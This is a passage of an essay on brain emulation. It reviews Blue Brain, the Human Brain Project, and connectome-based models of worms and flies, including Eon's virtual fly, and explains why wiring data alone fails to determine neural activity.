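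In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of mostly American laboratories, published the kind of data that Blue Brain had lacked. It used electron microscopes to image about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Scaled up to a cubic millimetre, Blue Brain's 2015 reconstruction has about 108,000 neurons and 630 million synapses, counting the estimated synapses from outside fibres. The agreement is only rough because the species, ages and brain areas differ, but Blue Brain's method seems to have got the totals about right. The totals were easier to get right than the specific connections, which researchers can see in the mouse data by following an axon to the cells it connects to.

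Modellers have begun to use wiring data from the MICrONS mouse. The study *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* simulated 210,000 neurons from a later Blue Brain model in two versions, one with the original connections and one rewired. The rewired version is named after Schneider-Mizell, whose team had traced inhibitory neurons in that mouse. Its wiring rules are more realistic, but they still produce a typical circuit rather than a copy of the mouse's own.

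### The Human Brain Project

Markram also coordinated the Human Brain Project, which began in October 2013. The European Commission had selected it that January as one of its first two "flagships", research programmes meant to run for about a decade. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review written for the Commission, quotes the project's original goal, which was to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". This is a looser sense of "emulate" than the roadmap's, since a machine could match a brain's capabilities without reproducing its internal dynamics. The proposal also included detailed brain models, starting with the mouse and working up to the human.

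Press reports put the Human Brain Project's budget at a billion euros or more; Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) gave €1.2 billion. Only about half of this was supposed to come from the European Commission. The 2014 plan called for roughly €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million a year, mostly from national governments, for partner projects. According to Pipa and colleagues, the project had received €607 million in EU funding by the time it ended.

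Many neuroscientists disliked the project from the start. In June 2014 its leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that removed a neuroscience subproject along with 18 laboratories. On 7 July critics published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach overly narrow, criticised its governance and lack of openness, and asked for a transparent review. If that failed, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers' grants, and they pledged not to apply for partner projects. More than 500 scientists signed the message within three days.

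The letter did not argue that simulating a brain was impossible. Zach Mainen, one of the signatories, came closer to a scientific objection when he told Scientific American, in *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, that the project "does not have a realistic plan for understanding brain function". This objection applies to the Human Brain Project, which had promised understanding, but not necessarily to the roadmap, which assumes that an emulation can work without anyone understanding the whole. The project's members replied that the letter divided the field, and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*.

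The project's board began a mediation process in September 2014, and a 27-member committee reported in March 2015. (Pipa and colleagues date the report to 2014, but March 2014 was before the mediation began.) The committee told the project to choose fewer and more achievable goals, restore cognitive neuroscience, open part of the budget to outsiders, and describe its aims "clearly and faithfully". The project changed its leadership and governance in response. It combined modelling upwards from detailed cells with research that started from behaviour, and devoted a growing share of its effort to EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and computing services.

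### What the two projects left behind

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. Pipa and colleagues credit it with producing more than 3,000 publications and a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, and with turning two brain-inspired computer systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services for outside researchers. EBRAINS held over 1,000 datasets and 250 models, and the Commission granted €38 million to develop it further until 2026. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, said in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* that the vision had been to change how neuroscience is done in the digital age, and that the project had succeeded. She has a good case by that standard, but it differs from the one in the original proposal.

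Pipa and colleagues were full of praise but wrote that the effort to link the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour was "still in its early phase". They found that use of the project's first platform for sharing patient data had remained limited.

The project came closest to modelling individuals with The Virtual Brain, software that simulates whole brain regions instead of single cells. Researchers take the connections between regions from a patient's brain scans, then fit the model to that patient's data. In 2024 a French trial involving 13 hospitals and an expected 356 patients was testing whether such models help surgeons decide where to operate for epilepsy. An emulation of a particular brain would need both this fit to an individual and the finer detail of Blue Brain's models, which are generic.

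Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. By then the mission was to develop methods for semi-automatically building models of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. This is far less than Markram had forecast at TED, but still a substantial achievement. The project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists more than 5,000 traced neurons, over 100,000 electrical recordings and more than 260 public software repositories. Other researchers can use the recordings even if they don't trust the models.

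An independent non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over in 2025 and offers the models to researchers as virtual laboratories. Former members of the project have continued to publish. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the anatomy of a much larger model of rat cortex, with about 4.2 million neurons. *Part II* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers its physiology.

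### Were money and computing power what was missing?

Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the most likely limits on large-scale simulation, and people involved in simulating the worm blamed a lack of money. The Human Brain Project received about 5,000 times what OpenWorm raised on Kickstarter, and Blue Brain had supercomputers for two decades. Neither project produced an emulation, so money and computers were not enough.

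The 2015 model was limited by a lack of measurements, above all of the strengths of most kinds of synapse, rather than by computing power. The team could already simulate every neuron in their piece of cortex as a compartment model, and a faster computer would only have run the same averages more quickly. Hardware still matters for a whole human brain. Pipa and colleagues wrote that large models at the scale of single cells take a huge investment in computing, beyond the reach of most researchers.

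The case against money is weaker, because neither project spent its budget on the roadmap's proposal to scan one brain finely enough to see its synapses and build the model from that scan. The Human Brain Project's atlas includes a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution, but synapses are far too small to trace in it. The reconstruction is based on slices 20 micrometres thick, 400 times as thick as those used to map the worm. The two projects mostly paid for models, software and infrastructure. Their failure to emulate a brain is therefore weak evidence of what the same money would have achieved if spent on measuring a single animal.

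MICrONS is a better guide to that. The consortium used calcium imaging to record some 75,000 neurons in a piece of mouse cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue to map its wiring. Blue Brain never had data like that for any animal. But the microscope images do not directly show the cells' ion channels or how strongly each synapse acts, so anyone emulating this piece of cortex would still have to infer both, much as Blue Brain did.

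## Why wiring alone does not determine a nervous system's activity

An electron-microscope map shows which neurons touch, where, and through how many synapses. To calculate what the neurons will do next, a modeller needs other facts that the images show poorly or not at all:

- Whether each synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. This depends on that cell's receptors as well as on the neurotransmitter.
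- How strong each synapse is. Modellers often assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, but their location and density matter too.
- Which ion channels each neuron has, and how many. Two cells with the same shape and connections can respond differently to the same input.
- Which neuropeptides each neuron releases, and which other cells can detect them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

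The wiring itself is also not fully settled, even when a connectome is called complete. Existing maps often miss gap junctions, and as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

### Tracing signals through the living worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how much these gaps matter, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and used calcium imaging to see which others responded. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, stimulating a neuron for a fraction of a second every half minute. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed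 the activity of the second, directly or through other cells.

The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons, but activating SAAD inhibited the neuron OLL. OLL has an unusual acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride. OpenWorm's default rule, under which only GABA inhibits, would wrongly treat this synapse as excitatory.

Randi's team then compared their measurements with a model based on anatomy, which took the strengths of connections from the connectome and their signs from gene expression, and allowed for indirect routes. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but the overall agreement was poor. R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was below 0 for response sizes, so the model did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection.

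The team next used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections missing from the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. This suggests that something outside the diagram was carrying signals, as White and colleagues had suspected in 1986. Randi's team tested the idea with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The mutants' signals matched the anatomy somewhat better than normal worms' did.

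The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak. Activating it still produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the anatomical model had predicted would not respond, and these responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, sometimes taking less than a second, so a modeller cannot treat neuropeptides simply as a slow background influence.

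Neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch, since agreement was poor even in the mutants. Some of it may come from the anatomical model, which used guesses about timing and other properties. The worms were also unusual, because every neuron had to make both a light-sensitive protein and a calcium indicator. *TWISP* (Sharma, Randi and colleagues, 2024) describes how difficult this is to do without killing the animal. The resulting strain crawls at a fifth of normal speed or less, and Randi and colleagues held the worms still during the experiment. But the responses to RID and the apparently silent synapses appear in the measurements without any model. The measured signals also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the anatomical model did.

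### What the recordings lack

Researchers can try to recover the missing facts by fitting a model to recordings of neural activity, but the recordings are limited. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 dataset in which Atanas and colleagues recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. The recordings captured about 150 neurons in the head, half the nervous system, at 1.7 images per second. A signal that takes half a second to arrive can fall between two images. The images also measure calcium, which is only an indirect measure of voltage.

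As of a 2025 report by Zanichelli's team, no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which have some 100,000 neurons. A newer zebrafish dataset, ZAPBench (2025), covers more than 70,000 neurons for two hours at about one image per second. It is especially useful because researchers are also mapping the same fish's wiring. Another group has imaged voltage directly in 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, but presented data from only one fish.

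Zanichelli's team estimates that the artificial networks of Simeon and colleagues would need recordings from about 8,400 worms, instead of 284, to predict 180 time steps (about two minutes) ahead instead of 20. Worms are cheap to raise, so this is possible. But more recordings of the same kind may still not determine the connections between neurons.

### Why a good fit can be wrong

Suppose that a neuron receives input from two others, whose activity is a and b, and responds according to

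response = w1·a + w2·b.

A modeller wants to find the weights w1 and w2 of a neuron whose response to two inputs, a and b, is w1a + w2b. If a and b are always equal in the recordings, the weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) fit equally well, because both give a response of 2a. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits too, and recording for longer does not help. The second synapse is inhibitory with the first pair of weights and excitatory with the second. An experimenter can distinguish the two pairs by setting a to 1 and keeping b at 0, which gives a response of 3 with the first pair and 1 with the second.

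This problem should arise often in worms, since most types of worm neuron come as a left and right pair with similar wiring and correlated activity. Real neurons rarely match exactly, but measurement noise can easily hide small differences that would distinguish the two solutions. The roadmap warned of a similar ambiguity in the ion channels of a single neuron.

Either solution works for predicting ordinary activity, but the wrong one fails when something new, such as an injury or an unfamiliar stimulus, activates one input without the other. It also fails as an emulation, which has to reproduce the internal causes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports this kind of failure in artificial networks fitted to electrical recordings. Standard networks poorly predicted the results of optogenetic perturbations that were absent from the fitting data. Adding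 biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved some of the predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

Knowing the wiring is a much stronger constraint. To study how much it helps, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used an artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how sharply each one responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of their several teachers were based on fly connectomes, one on a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other on the system that tracks heading in adults.

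With recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the size of the network. A modeller may therefore need no more recordings for a network of 10,000 neurons than for one of 100 if the activity of each is always some mixture of five patterns. Modellers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

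This result is encouraging for emulation, but the experiment was easier than emulating a real nervous system. The student obeyed the same kind of equations as the teacher, and no signals travelled outside the connections it had. A worm's connectome doesn't provide the strengths and signs of the synapses, and it leaves out the neuropeptides altogether. An emulation would also have to perform much better than "well above chance".

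### The fly as counter-evidence

The best evidence that wiring can go a long way comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of its central brain with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The modellers took the sign of each connection from the neurotransmitter that software predicted from the microscope images, and set its strength by

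strength = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts.

At this strength, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The strength, 0.275, was the model's only free parameter. Shiu's team chose it so that tasting sugar activates the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, and found that the results held when they changed it by 30%. They took the other values from earlier models and recordings. Although the model has no ion channels, neuromodulators or gap junctions, it predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions.

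In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and trained its unknown parameters on a visual task. The network predicted the responses of real neurons.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues have since given Shiu's approach a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They applied the same parameters to a different fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. After specifying what would count as success, they stimulated 15 pathways with known functions. As a control, they repeated each test on a network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

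Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar activated the proboscis neuron and bitter tastes suppressed it. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. Four failed outright, and the other four gave partial or ambiguous results. The failures largely correspond to what a wiring diagram omits:

- The neuron that triggers escape did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in a real fly gap junctions join the two. Adding the connection by hand fixed this.
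- Two neurons that steer the fly turned it the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent. In a real fly at least one of them works by reducing activity on one side of the body, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. Background activity corrected one of them fully and the other only on one side.
- Every odour activated about 68% of the cells in the fly's centre for learning smells, against 5 to 10% in a real fly. The modellers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% to get a realistic figure. The software had also mistaken an important inhibitory neuron for an excitatory one, though correcting this was not enough.

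Minnick's team also connected the network to a simulated body. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% for the rewired network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards an odour. The connectome supplied one number, which determines whether and how strongly the fly is attracted. In a separate test, flies with the smell-learning centre removed never reached a source, but they reached every source when the modellers held that number constant. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the connectome computes the turns.

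The fly results are compatible with the worm results. In both animals, strong anatomical pathways are a reasonable guide to which neurons affect which. Predicting the activity of a whole network over time is harder, especially when it contains loops that sustain their own activity. The worm may also be an unusually difficult case, because peptides can quickly diffuse across its tiny body. Randi's team suggests this kind of signaling may work less well in larger brains.

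### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems used Shiu's model as the brain of its virtual fly in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, Eon's technical account published on 10 March, describes something far more modest, an integration of existing models that simulates "only a handful of behaviors". In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, and then eats.

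Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads out a few of its neurons. Two of these control steering, another sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. A real fly has over a thousand neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. Eon set by hand how strongly each output signal affects the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company calls the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

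The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, which differs somewhat from the company's description of hand-chosen connections and imitation-trained controllers. In both accounts, the leg movements come from training rather than from the connectome, so realistic walking is as poor evidence for the brain model here as it was in the digital sphinx.

Eon's account does not include a comparison with a randomly connected network. The body also adds little evidence about the brain, because Shiu's model had already reproduced the feeding and grooming circuits without a body. The body could even hide errors, because Eon converts the activity of the two steering neurons directly into turns, so its fly can turn the right way without a working nerve cord. In Minnick's model, where the same neurons had to act through the nerve cord, they often turned the fly the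 wrong way. Eon itself says that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

### Perturbing every neuron

To fill in what the wiring leaves out, Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 using comprehensive perturbation experiments to work out how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs. They would then use the results to simulate the worm's full range of behaviour. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Kording, 2025) also argues for applying new tools to entire brains, starting with *C. elegans*. Dalrymple planned similar work in 2011, before the tools for it existed.

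Haspel's group expects to need thousands of hours of experiments, whereas Randi's worms provided at most 75 hours. One reason for the difference is that neurons may respond to a combination of inputs in ways that can't be predicted from activating each input separately. With 300 neurons there are 44,850 pairs, and testing each pair once, at one every 30 seconds, would take about 370 hours. Testing every group of three would take about 37,000 hours, or over four years of continuous recording. Experimenters will therefore have to choose which perturbations to test, perhaps using a model to identify the most informative ones.

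Haspel's group has not published a budget, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The closest estimate is in a short summary of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), which lists a "C. elegans end-to-end proposal" among projects costing roughly $10 million or more, one tier below those costing $100 million. In the same summary, filling gaps in the electrophysiology of worms, flies or zebrafish is listed at $1 million or more.
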